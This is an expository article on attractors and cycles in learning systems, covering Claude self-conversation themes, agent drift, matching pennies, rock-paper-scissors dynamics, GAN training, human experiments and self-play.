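| Still in the new group | about 16% at all sizes up to 400 tokens | about 50% at 1,500 tokens |

With the shorter memory, the program had usually deleted the inserted text before the final measurement, so a longer memory helps a disturbance last.

In loops that replace their text, inserting text changed between 12% and 32% of endings when the model received the insertion for one step and only its own output became the next state. When the inserted text itself became the next state, the loops seemed to change direction almost every time. This was mostly an artefact, because the insertion changed the state whatever the model did.

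### Two copies of one model in conversation

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and known behaviour, for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The card, as quoted in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025), reports that two copies of Claude talking to each other without a task showed a "consistent gravitation toward consciousness exploration" and spiritual themes. It calls the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The conversations typically end with thanks and blessings, followed by little more than stage directions for silence.

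*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online commentary, reports that about 100% of open-ended conversations reach this state. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later test with more varied results. The test consisted of 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models, and each conversation began with an instruction that the model could act freely.

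| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | "Performativity" | about 46% |

"Performativity" here presumably refers to whether the model's words are only a performance, not to predictions that change their outcomes. The 35% for Opus 4 doesn't necessarily contradict the commentary's 100%, because the two figures may measure different things. A conversation can have another main topic and still end in spiritual language.

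Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes 1,160 simulated conversations between an auditor model and each of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, mostly about extreme scenarios such as requests for help with weapons. The models rarely made unprompted spiritual statements, and Anthropic found no clear change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. These conversations lasted 24 to 64 turns, so length alone does not produce the pattern.

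### Possible explanations

One explanation is that the conversation amplifies a small bias. Let $x_t$ be the strength of a theme in turn $t$. Suppose that each reply keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the theme in the previous turn and adds a small amount $b$ of its own:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + b.$$

The theme then settles at $b/(1-\rho)$. With $b = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.97$, it reaches 0.40 after 30 turns and 0.67 in the long run, more than thirty times the bias in a single reply. If the other speaker keeps changing the subject and $\rho$ falls to 0.5, the theme stays below 0.04. This model is only an illustration, but it shows how a tendency too weak to notice in one answer could dominate a long conversation between two copies that share it.

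A second explanation is training, which may have included many conversations in which machines start discussing consciousness, or may have rewarded warmth and agreement. A third is the format, in which the copies have no task, receive no new information, and must each reply even when they have nothing left to say. When Anthropic let Opus 4 end conversations, it ended those with itself at turn 7 on average, so having to continue may explain some of the empty exchanges at the end.

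These explanations are compatible. Training could supply the bias, the format could remove anything that would counteract it, and repetition could amplify it. The favourite topic differs between models in the same 30-turn test, so something about the individual models must matter. The auditor's conversations suggest that the format or the partner matters too, although their subjects also differed. Neither comparison identifies the training data responsible or measures how much repetition amplifies the bias. Pairing different models and starting them on many different topics would test these explanations more directly.

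### What this means for long-running agents

An *agent* is a language model in a program that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. Its context may contain hundreds of its own earlier outputs, so it could start to repeat itself or drift. Farid's failed remedy suggests that once an agent has begun to repeat itself, more randomness may not be enough, and its context may need to be changed, for instance by removing the repeated passages. Kaplanski's results imply that the rule for what an agent remembers affects how long it stays off course after reading misleading text.

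The experiments do not show that agents in general will settle, cycle or drift. They mostly fed models their own text, in runs of at most a few dozen steps or a few hundred tokens, and many of the models were small or are now old. A working agent also receives test results, error messages and replies from users. This information can counteract a bias, much as fresh real data do when developers train models on generated text, but none of these studies measured how much of it an agent needs.

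Stability in these experiments also doesn't show that the content is correct. Kaplanski notes that his method measures where a text lies among other texts, not whether it is true, so an agent that keeps repeating the same false claim would count as stable.

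## Two learners with opposed interests: matching pennies

*Matching pennies* is the simplest game between learners with opposed interests. Two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the sides are the same and loses a point to the mismatcher if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

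### The multiplicative weights rule

Suppose that the players repeat the game and learn by *multiplicative weights*, which shifts probability towards actions that do well against the opponent's current strategy. If action $i$ has probability $x_i$ and an average payoff of $v_i$, its next probability is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{a v_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{a v_j}},$$

where $a$ is the step size.

Let $p$ be the matcher's probability of showing heads and $q$ the mismatcher's. On average, heads earns the matcher $2q-1$ and tails earns $1-2q$. Suppose $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$. Heads earns the matcher 0.4 and tails −0.4, so the weights become $0.5\,e^{0.2} = 0.611$ and $0.5\,e^{-0.2} = 0.409$. Dividing by their sum gives $p = 0.60$. The mismatcher stays at 0.7, because heads and tails both earn it 0 on average when $p = 0.5$. In the next round, $p$ rises to 0.69 and $q$ falls to 0.66.

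When the mismatcher shows heads more than half the time, the matcher moves towards heads. This makes heads a losing choice for the mismatcher, who moves towards tails. Once $q$, the mismatcher's probability of heads, falls below one half, the matcher moves towards tails too. Each player's improvement undoes the other's, and the pair of strategies circles the equilibrium.

### Why the form of the step matters

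The rule is simpler in terms of the log-odds $u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$:

$$u' = u + 2a(2q-1), \qquad v' = v - 2a(2p-1).$$

Close to the equilibrium this is approximately $u' = u + av$ and $v' = v - au$. The same equations describe gradient steps in a game where one player picks a number $x$ and receives $xy$, while the other picks $y$ and receives $-xy$. If both move at once, then

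$$x' = x + a y, \qquad y' = y - a x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+a^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $a = 0.1$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step, so the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. The multipliers $1 \pm ia$ lie outside the unit circle for every step size. Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium, and shrinking the steps over time cannot bring them to it. When a single network is trained, by contrast, a small enough step makes a minimum stable.

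With infinitely small steps, the players move in a circle around the equilibrium. A finite step follows the circle's tangent and so ends outside it, as Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. They study players who take turns, so the second player responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one. In this game, $x^2 + y^2 + a\,xy$ then stays exactly constant, which keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium when the step size $a$ is below 2.

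The *extragradient* method makes the players spiral inwards. Each player first calculates a trial step, then returns to the starting point and moves along the slope found at the trial point:

$$\hat x = x + ay, \quad \hat y = y - ax, \qquad x' = x + a\hat y, \quad y' = y - a\hat x.$$

Every step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - a^2 + a^4$, which is below 1 for any step size below 1. The *optimistic* method avoids the second slope calculation by extrapolating from the previous round, using twice the current slope minus the previous one.

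| Update rule, with $a = 0.1$ | Distance after 100 steps, from a start at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Infinitely small steps over the same total time | 1 |
| Alternating steps | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |

### Recurrence with infinitely small steps

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of rules called *follow the regularised leader*. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, and chooses the mixed strategy with the highest total minus a penalty $h$ on extreme strategies. Different penalties give different rules. As the steps become infinitely small, multiplicative weights turns into the *replicator dynamics*, which biologists use to model natural selection:

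$$\dot x_i = x_i\Big(v_i - \sum_j x_j v_j\Big).$$

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a recurrence theorem for the whole family of regularized learning rules in continuous time. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

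Their proof works with the differences between the accumulated payoffs of a player's actions. These payoffs depend on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, and it follows that learning preserves volume. A set of starting points can change shape, but it cannot shrink towards a single point. The proof also uses a conserved quantity,

$$G = \sum_i \big[h_i^*(y_i) - \langle y_i, x_i^*\rangle\big].$$

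Here $y_i$ lists player $i$'s accumulated payoffs, $x_i^*$ is the player's equilibrium strategy, and $h_i^*(y_i)$ is the highest value of total payoff minus penalty that the player can reach. Because $G$ stays constant, the payoff differences stay bounded. Henri Poincaré proved that bounded, volume-preserving motion from almost every starting point keeps returning close to that point.

For the replicator dynamics in matching pennies, a constant $G$ means that the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. From $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, the players pass through (0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5) and return to their starting point. Every starting point has its own loop, so these loops are not limit cycles. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove that this kind of learning has no attractor smaller than the whole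 space of strategies in games where profitable switches by one player at a time lead from any combination of actions to any other. Matching pennies is such a game.

If no equilibrium uses all the actions, the probability of playing those that appear in no equilibrium falls towards zero, and the players keep cycling among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play can converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and it uses pure strategies.

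### Fixed steps lead to the boundary

With steps of fixed size, $G$ is no longer constant. In the example with $a = 0.5$, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ falls from 0.0525 to 0.0482 in two rounds, so the players have moved to a wider loop. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions, play moves away from equilibrium and approaches the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. The result still holds if the players use different step sizes, decreasing step sizes or different rules from the family. According to *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, some researchers had expected the rule to behave like the replicator dynamics.

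Play keeps cycling as it approaches the boundary. In matching pennies, the swings in the log-odds grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With $a = 0.1$, a cycle near the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, a cycle takes more than 500, and for most of it each player is either almost certain to show heads or almost certain to show tails.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove that multiplicative weights with a fixed step is chaotic in the space of accumulated payoffs. Their method is to follow the volume of a small set of starting points. For matching pennies, in log-odds, one round multiplies the area of such a set by

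$$1 + 16a^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

At the equilibrium with $a = 0.1$, the area grows by 1% per round and doubles in about 70 rounds. In general, a tiny difference takes at most on the order of $1/a^2$ rounds to double.

This is weaker than chaos in the sense of bounded motion that stays sensitive to its starting point forever. Exponential growth is guaranteed only while all probabilities stay above some fixed minimum, and near the boundary the factor above approaches 1. The accumulated payoffs are also unbounded. Cheung and Piliouras show that the total volume can grow no faster than a power of time, and they use this to prove that some starting points must lead towards the boundary. The theorem therefore shows that forecasts of play quickly lose accuracy while both players are mixing. Bounded chaos can appear once the players have three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

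### What the time average is worth

Although play moves away from the equilibrium, its average approaches it. Every round adds $2a(2q-1)$ to the matcher's log-odds, so over $T$ rounds

$$\text{average of } (2q-1) = \frac{u_T - u_0}{2aT}.$$

If the log-odds grow more slowly than $T$, the right-hand side goes to zero and the average of $q$ goes to one half. In the example with $a = 0.1$, the log-odds swing between about −27 and 27 after 10,000 rounds, and the average of $q$ is within one percentage point of one half.

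The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game when both players' regret per round goes to zero. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that gradient descent with fixed steps achieves this when each player has two actions, even though play diverges from the equilibrium. With the alternating best replies in the penalty-kick example, regret per round did not go to zero, and their average was wrong.

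A developer who stops training and deploys the last iterate gets the strategy from one moment of the cycle. If that strategy shows heads 99% of the time, an opponent who notices can win 0.98 points per round on average, whereas the strategy averaged over training would lose nothing. Averaging a short list of probabilities is easy, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out that nobody has a clear method for averaging strategies that neural networks represent. The developer could instead store many versions from the training run and pick one at random before every round. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, but it needs more storage and fails if the opponent can tell which version is playing.

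Outside zero-sum games, even the average may not converge. One example is fictitious play, in which players choose the best reply to their opponent's average past behaviour. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a proof that, in two-player games with an equilibrium using all actions, the average does not converge if fictitious play follows a repeating sequence of more than four outcomes. This result does not cover matching pennies, whose cycle has exactly four.

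### Remedies for the last iterate

Substituting the trial point into the extragradient rule gives $x' = x + ay - a^2x$. In this game, an extragradient step is therefore a plain step plus a small pull towards zero. *Regularisation* adds such a pull deliberately, through a penalty of $\tfrac{d}{2}x^2$ for one player and $\tfrac{d}{2}y^2$ for the other. The multipliers become $1 - ad \pm ia$, and a value of $d$ slightly above $a/2$ turns the spiral inwards.

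The two methods settle at different points when the equilibrium is not at zero. If the payoff is $(x-1)y$, the equilibrium is $x = 1$, $y = 0$. With $d = 0.1$, the regularised players settle at $x = 0.99$, $y = 0.10$. This error is permanent, like the one a penalty caused in the road forecasts. Extragradient steps don't cause this error, because the trial step has length zero at the equilibrium.

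Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, showed that the last iterate of an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in games where players choose probabilities, extending earlier results for games where they choose any number. But convergence can be extremely slow. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, measure progress by the *exploitability gap*, the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply. For any small number $\delta$, they construct a game with two actions per player in which the gap is still above a fixed level after $1/\delta$ rounds.

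At the equilibrium of their game, one player chooses an action with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, about 99% for $\delta = 0.01$. Early in training that action earns more than the other, so it builds up a large lead in total payoff. Its probability comes so close to 1 that Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate it. When the action stops earning more, the lead takes a long time to disappear, and meanwhile the opponent moves past the equilibrium. The optimistic gradient method updates the probabilities directly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so it cannot build up such a lead. Its gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

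All these rules assume that a player learns what every action would have earned. Fiegel and colleagues prove that if players see only the payoff of the action they took, no method can guarantee a gap for the last iterate that shrinks faster than $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for the average. At these rates, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate and 100 times as many for the average. This is because when the opponent is close to equilibrium, all of a player's useful actions earn almost the same, so the player learns little about the game from each round.

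Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, reach the $T^{-1/4}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives a method whose last iterate converges faster, at the $T^{-1/2}$ rate, when players can also see their opponent's actions.

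### Persistent noise

In practice, players often estimate their slopes from random samples. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the noise in these estimates never fades. In the $xy$ game with infinitely small steps, the regular loops of the noiseless game disappear. With noise of strength $\sigma$, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium grows by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the players start at distance 1, it reaches 3 after 100 units. Chance sometimes brings the players closer to the equilibrium, but the average time until they get closer than they started by any given amount is infinite.

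If each player's payoff also falls with the square of that player's own number, the players instead keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. In the basic example of Lotidis and colleagues, their mean squared distance from it levels off at $\sigma^2$. Lotidis and colleagues prove that the same contrast holds for steps of a fixed, finite size, which are common in practice because they are easier to tune than a step-size schedule and reach a rough solution sooner.

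Regularisation can therefore limit the effect of noise as well as the spiral. In the $xy$ game with penalty $d$, the mean squared distance from equilibrium levels off at $\sigma^2/d$, which gives a typical distance of 0.32 when $\sigma = d = 0.1$. A larger penalty reduces the fluctuations but increases the permanent error when the equilibrium is not at zero.

Extragradient steps also limit how far noise pushes the learners from the equilibrium, but smaller steps do not reduce that distance. If every slope has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the pull towards the equilibrium and the added variance are both proportional to the square of the step size, $a^2$, so the typical distance is about $1.4\,\sigma$ for any small step size.

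### Generative adversarial networks

These questions became practical in machine learning with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Each network trains against the other.

The $xy$ game can be written as a very small GAN. Every real example is the number 0, the generator always produces the number $x$, and the discriminator gives any input $z$ the score $yz$. The generator is trained to raise the score of its output, so its payoff is $xy$. The discriminator is trained to score real examples, which always get 0, above the generator's output, so its payoff is $-xy$. The correct output is $x = 0$, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. Bailey and colleagues note that developers commonly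 update the two networks in turn, which avoids storing old parameters. Here, alternating updates stop the spiral from growing, but the generator's output keeps oscillating around 0.

Instability in GANs motivated much of the work on last-iterate convergence, including that of Daskalakis and Panageas. Cheung and Piliouras cite studies in which look-ahead methods improved GAN training, and others in which averaging worked well for many network designs without necessarily making the training converge. The theorems cover much simpler games than real GANs, whose payoffs curve in complicated ways. Cheung and Piliouras also cite a finding that in such games optimistic methods, which suppress circling, can stabilise points that are not even local equilibria.

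## Rock-paper-scissors, in the laboratory and in self-play training

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action one third of the time. Suppose the first player shows paper and the second shows rock, and they then take turns switching to the best reply. The second player switches to scissors, the first to rock, the second to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock and the first to paper, so after six switches they are back where they began.

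One player wins in each of these six outcomes, and the other three are ties. The cycle includes no ties, but the payoff for a tie strongly affects how learners behave.

### Chaos between two learners

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn by the replicator dynamics. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. A tie gives the first player $\epsilon_x$ and the second $\epsilon_y$, both between −1 and 1. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show the same kind of programme, one may still make it better. The game is zero-sum when $\epsilon_x = -\epsilon_y$, and their common size is then called $\epsilon$.

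In matching pennies, two probabilities describe the state, and the conserved quantity confines them to a loop. Rock-paper-scissors needs four, because each player has two free probabilities. The zero-sum game still has a conserved quantity, but the state can move in the remaining three dimensions, which is enough for chaos. This is called *Hamiltonian chaos*, after Hamilton's equations, which also describe the motion of planets. It has no attractor, so the starting point permanently affects the motion.

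Sato and colleagues started the second player at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The first player started at 50% rock and a small probability of paper, which they varied. They then estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent:

| First player's initial probability of paper | Exponent, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Exponent, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
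| 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 0.04 | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |

An exponent of 0.062 means that a tiny difference doubles about every 11 units of time, roughly the time players who stay near the equilibrium take to circle it once. With $\epsilon = 0$, all the exponents were zero within numerical error, and the motion was regular. For larger $\epsilon$, regular and chaotic paths are finely mixed, so there is no general way to tell from the starting point which kind will follow. In both cases, the players' average payoffs are the same as at the equilibrium, but fluctuate more.

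When the tie payoffs do not sum to zero, play approaches the boundary. With $\epsilon_x = -0.1$ and $\epsilon_y = 0.05$, each player stays close to rock for a while, then paper, then scissors, and the stays lengthen steadily. The path follows a *heteroclinic cycle*, slowing down near one fixed point after another. With $\epsilon_x = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_y = -0.05$, the stays also lengthen on average, but irregularly. Sato and colleagues call this an infinitely persistent chaotic transient, because the irregularity continues even though play keeps approaching the boundary.

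They argue that chaos could persist among intelligent players. A player who notices a regular pattern in an opponent's learning can profit by anticipating the next move, but a chaotic pattern is hard to exploit. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic. The simulations do not test this, since neither player tries to forecast the other.

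The result also depends on the learners having perfect memory. *Coupled Replicator Equations* finds that when learners gradually forget old payoffs, the system no longer preserves volume and can have limit cycles and chaotic attractors.

### Shapley's game: an equilibrium that repels

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that in fictitious play, where each player responds to the opponent's average past behavior, play can move away from a game's only equilibrium and approach a six-step cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou say this result undermined the widespread belief that learning justifies Nash equilibrium.

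A version of rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. A win scores 2, a loss scores 0, and a tie scores −1 for each player. Play follows the same six outcomes as before but stays at each one for many rounds, because a new action becomes the best reply only when its total score against the opponent's past moves catches up with the current action's.

Suppose that the last three stages lasted 1, 2 and 4 rounds, and that the first player is now playing paper against scissors. Rock would beat scissors, but its total fell behind that of the action in use by 2 points per round in the first of those stages, 1 in the second and 3 in the third, leaving a deficit of 2 + 2 + 12 = 16 points. Rock now makes up 2 points per round, so this stage lasts 8 rounds. The next lasts 16, and each full cycle takes 64 times as long as the one before.

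The averages therefore never settle. By the end of a paper stage, the first player has shown paper in about 76% of rounds so far, and later the same happens with rock. Yet both players do better than at the equilibrium, where each scores an average of one third of a point per round. The cycle has no ties, and each player's average payoff swings between about 0.67 and 1.33.

If only the tie payoff changes, to 1 for each player, the two payoffs always add up to 2, and the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. By the same calculation, the stages can then stay the same length forever. Each stage becomes a smaller share of the past, so the average now approaches the equilibrium.

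### Testing whether a cycle is stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou generalise this calculation to any finite game. They begin with the *preference graph*, which has a point for every combination of actions. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can make the switch alone without lowering their own payoff, and the arrow's weight is that player's gain.

The analysis uses a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Between switches, all actions stay fixed and the accumulated payoffs grow linearly, so multiplying the payoffs at one switch by a matrix gives the payoffs at the next. The product of the matrices for all the arrows in a cycle is a single matrix for a full lap. The cycle is stable if this matrix has one eigenvalue larger than all the others, and if payoffs in the proportions given by its eigenvector produce the switches in the right order, with positive time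 between them.

The largest multiplier at a stable cycle is above 1, whereas all the multipliers at a stable fixed point are below 1 in size. This is because this matrix acts on accumulated payoffs, which grow from lap to lap, while stability depends on their proportions. In the example above, the largest multiplier is 64, and a departure from the pattern of doubling stages shrinks by a factor of 512 per lap relative to the length of the stages.

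The same test works for the replicator dynamics. Once one action has a large lead in accumulated payoff, a replicator player chooses it almost all the time, much as a best-reply player would. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the difference between the two players' paths over one lap of the cycle shrinks to zero as the leads grow, so a cycle is stable under one rule exactly when it is stable under the other.

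If a cycle has no exits, players who switch only along arrows cannot leave it, so no calculation is needed. In the example, the winner of a round cannot gain by switching. The loser gains by switching to the action that would win, but does worse by switching to a tie. Exactly one arrow therefore leaves each of the six outcomes, and it leads to the next outcome in the cycle.

The proof must still show that nearby paths approach the same pattern. A player's next action falls behind while it is unused, and the current stage must last until that action catches up. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that in a cycle of more than four steps, these deficits make the stages grow longer without limit, which rules out other lasting patterns. The cycle is then an attractor of the replicator dynamics. A four-step cycle without exits can involve only two players with two actions each, and it behaves like matching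 pennies, with infinitely many loops and stages that do not grow.

A set of outcomes is a *sink equilibrium* if players can follow arrows from any member to any other but cannot leave the set. The six-step cycle is a sink equilibrium in Shapley's game and in a three-player game that James Jordan published in 1993. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who loses with rock against paper can gain by switching to scissors, which wins, or to paper, which ties. Players can therefore leave the cycle, so the theorem does not apply. Biggar and Papadimitriou's test only checks a cycle that someone has already proposed, so they leave open how hard it is to find a stable cycle in a large game.

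### What preferences cannot predict

All the games that Sato and colleagues studied have the same preference graph, because a tie is always better than a loss and worse than a win. Their behaviour still ranges from regular motion to chaos. The graph's arrows show which switches are profitable but not by how much.

Abbadi and colleagues prove that even the stability of a closed set of outcomes can depend on the size of the payoffs. In their example, three players have two actions each, so the eight outcomes are the corners of a cube. Seven of the corners form a closed set, because no profitable switch leads from them to the eighth. Even so, learners who start near the faces made up entirely of those seven corners may not stay near them. When the first two players mix evenly on the top face, the third gains on average by moving down, and play drifts into mixtures that include the eighth corner.

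They offer a condition that does guarantee stability. For any outcome inside the set and any outcome outside it, add up what each player would gain by switching alone from the inside outcome to their part of the outside one. If this sum is never above zero, and no single profitable or neutral switch leads out of the set, the set is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. In the Shapley example, the sums from paper against rock to the three ties are −3, −1 and 0, so the six-step cycle meets the condition. For sets formed by restricting each player to certain actions, the arrows alone are enough to establish stability.

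### Experiments with people

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested groups of eight people in which each person played against the group's average choice. Players could choose any mixture of the three actions by clicking in a triangle, coloured to show what each mixture would currently earn. The experiment used three games, each with an equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors and a payoff of 48 points at that equilibrium.

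| | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 36 | 60 |
| Rock beats scissors | 66 to 24 | 66 to 0 |
| Paper beats rock | 96 to 24 | 72 to 0 |
| Scissors beat paper | 96 to 30 | 72 to 30 |

The third game was unstable, with the direction of the best replies reversed. In the theory for a single population, stability depends on whether the product of the three payoff gains from winning instead of tying is larger than the product of the three reductions from losing instead of tying. In the stable game these products are 108,000 and 864, so best replies should lead to the equilibrium. In the unstable game they are swapped, so play should approach a limit cycle. High payoffs for ties cause instability here because they reward people for copying the most common action, whereas in Shapley's game low payoffs for ties reward two separate players for choosing different actions.

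To separate cycles from noise, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. Their index is the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. It should be near 0 for random wandering, which crosses about equally often each way, and it is 1 or −1 when all crossings go the same way. Each condition had six independent groups. *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”* (Wang, Zhu and Xu, 2013) corrected the counting method, and the numbers below include those corrections.

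| Condition | Counter-clockwise crossings per three-minute period | Clockwise crossings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, gradual changes | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Stable, instant changes | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Stable, one mixture every 9 seconds | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Stable, one pure action every 9 seconds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Unstable, gradual changes | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
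| Unstable, one pure action every 9 seconds | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Unstable and reversed, gradual changes | 0.3 | 8.5 | −0.93 |

The reversed game gives the most convincing evidence. The screen was the same and the actions had neutral labels, yet the groups cycled in the opposite direction, as expected from the payoffs. A habit of clicking in a certain order could not explain the reversal.

The prediction for the stable game was only partly right. The cycles were smaller than in the unstable game but did not disappear, and even in later periods the groups stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people responded in steps large enough to keep the cycle going. In the unstable games, the cycles were smaller than the theoretical limit cycle, which fits a model where people choose their replies imprecisely.

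It is less clear whether the stable game also cycles when everyone moves at once. With the corrected count, cycling is still not significant for a line that starts at the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues found significant cycles in both conditions after moving the line closer to the actual average behaviour, but they searched over possible positions, which makes a chance finding more likely. For pure actions, their line starts at 22% rock and 40% paper, whereas the groups averaged 25% and 32%, and the index is only 0.14.

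A larger experiment gives better evidence for cycles with simultaneous moves. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds in randomly drawn pairs, and the players learned only their own result and their opponent's action. A tie paid 1 and a loss paid 0. A win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, with twelve groups each. In theory, the equilibrium is unstable for win payoffs below 2 and stable for those above 2.

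For every round, they measured the angle by which the group's mix of actions turned around the point of equal shares. The groups turned in the direction from rock to paper to scissors at a mean rate of 0.018 to 0.031 cycles per round, whereas forward and backward turns would cancel over time if people chose independently at random. This is only five to nine full turns in 300 rounds, but the net rotation was significant for all five payoffs. It did not weaken in the second half of the session, and it did not clearly differ between stable and unstable payoffs.

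Individual players hardly cycled when a win paid 2 or more, and on average they chose each action about a third of the time. The group pattern came from how players reacted to results. Winners tended to repeat their action, and losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent, at least when a win paid 2 or more. If rock is slightly too common, paper players win more often and stay with paper, while scissors players lose more often and switch to paper, so the group shifts towards paper.

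A model with only these reactions gave rates between 0.017 and 0.035, close to the measured ones, while a model in which players considered only their own last action gave rates near zero. The first model's reaction probabilities came from the same players, and nothing else was fitted, so it explains how the group cycles but not why people react this way. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found the same tendency after a loss in people playing against a computer that chose at random. Switching could not have helped these players, which suggests a habit rather than a successful adaptation.

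### Why self-play can go round in circles

In *self-play*, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. If each new version trains only to beat the previous one, a program learning rock-paper-scissors goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first and loses to the second. A chart comparing each version only with its predecessor would misleadingly show constant progress.

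One remedy is fictitious play, which trains each version against all earlier ones. Suppose the first version plays rock, and each new version changes its action when two replies are equally good. The next two versions then play paper, the next three scissors, the next three rock, and so on. After 300 versions, each action's share is within about one percentage point of one third. The individual versions still cycle, so the developer must deploy a mixture of them, as in matching pennies.

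AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the highest rank of human players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more elaborate form of this idea. Its developers kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a "league". The main agents trained partly against themselves and partly against these copies, and they more often faced opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Later agents therefore still had to handle strategies that had worked earlier.

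DeepMind's comparisons showed that plain self-play could produce a strong agent that was nonetheless more likely to lose to some of its own earlier versions. Such forgetting is weaker evidence than a measured cycle, because training may simply overwrite an old skill, even in a game where strategies can be ranked from worst to best. To demonstrate a cycle, developers would have to find versions that beat each other in a circle and show that training returns to similar strategies.

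Training against past opponents also has limits. The guarantee for fictitious play covers two-player zero-sum games and assumes that each version finds the best reply, which a neural network can only approximate. In Shapley's game, replying to the opponent's entire past is what makes the cycle grow.

Developers now train language models by self-play too. In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues trained a model on simple zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, and reported that its mathematical reasoning improved. When the training did not correct for the different advantages of the two roles, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, which is a collapse towards one poor behaviour rather than a cycle.

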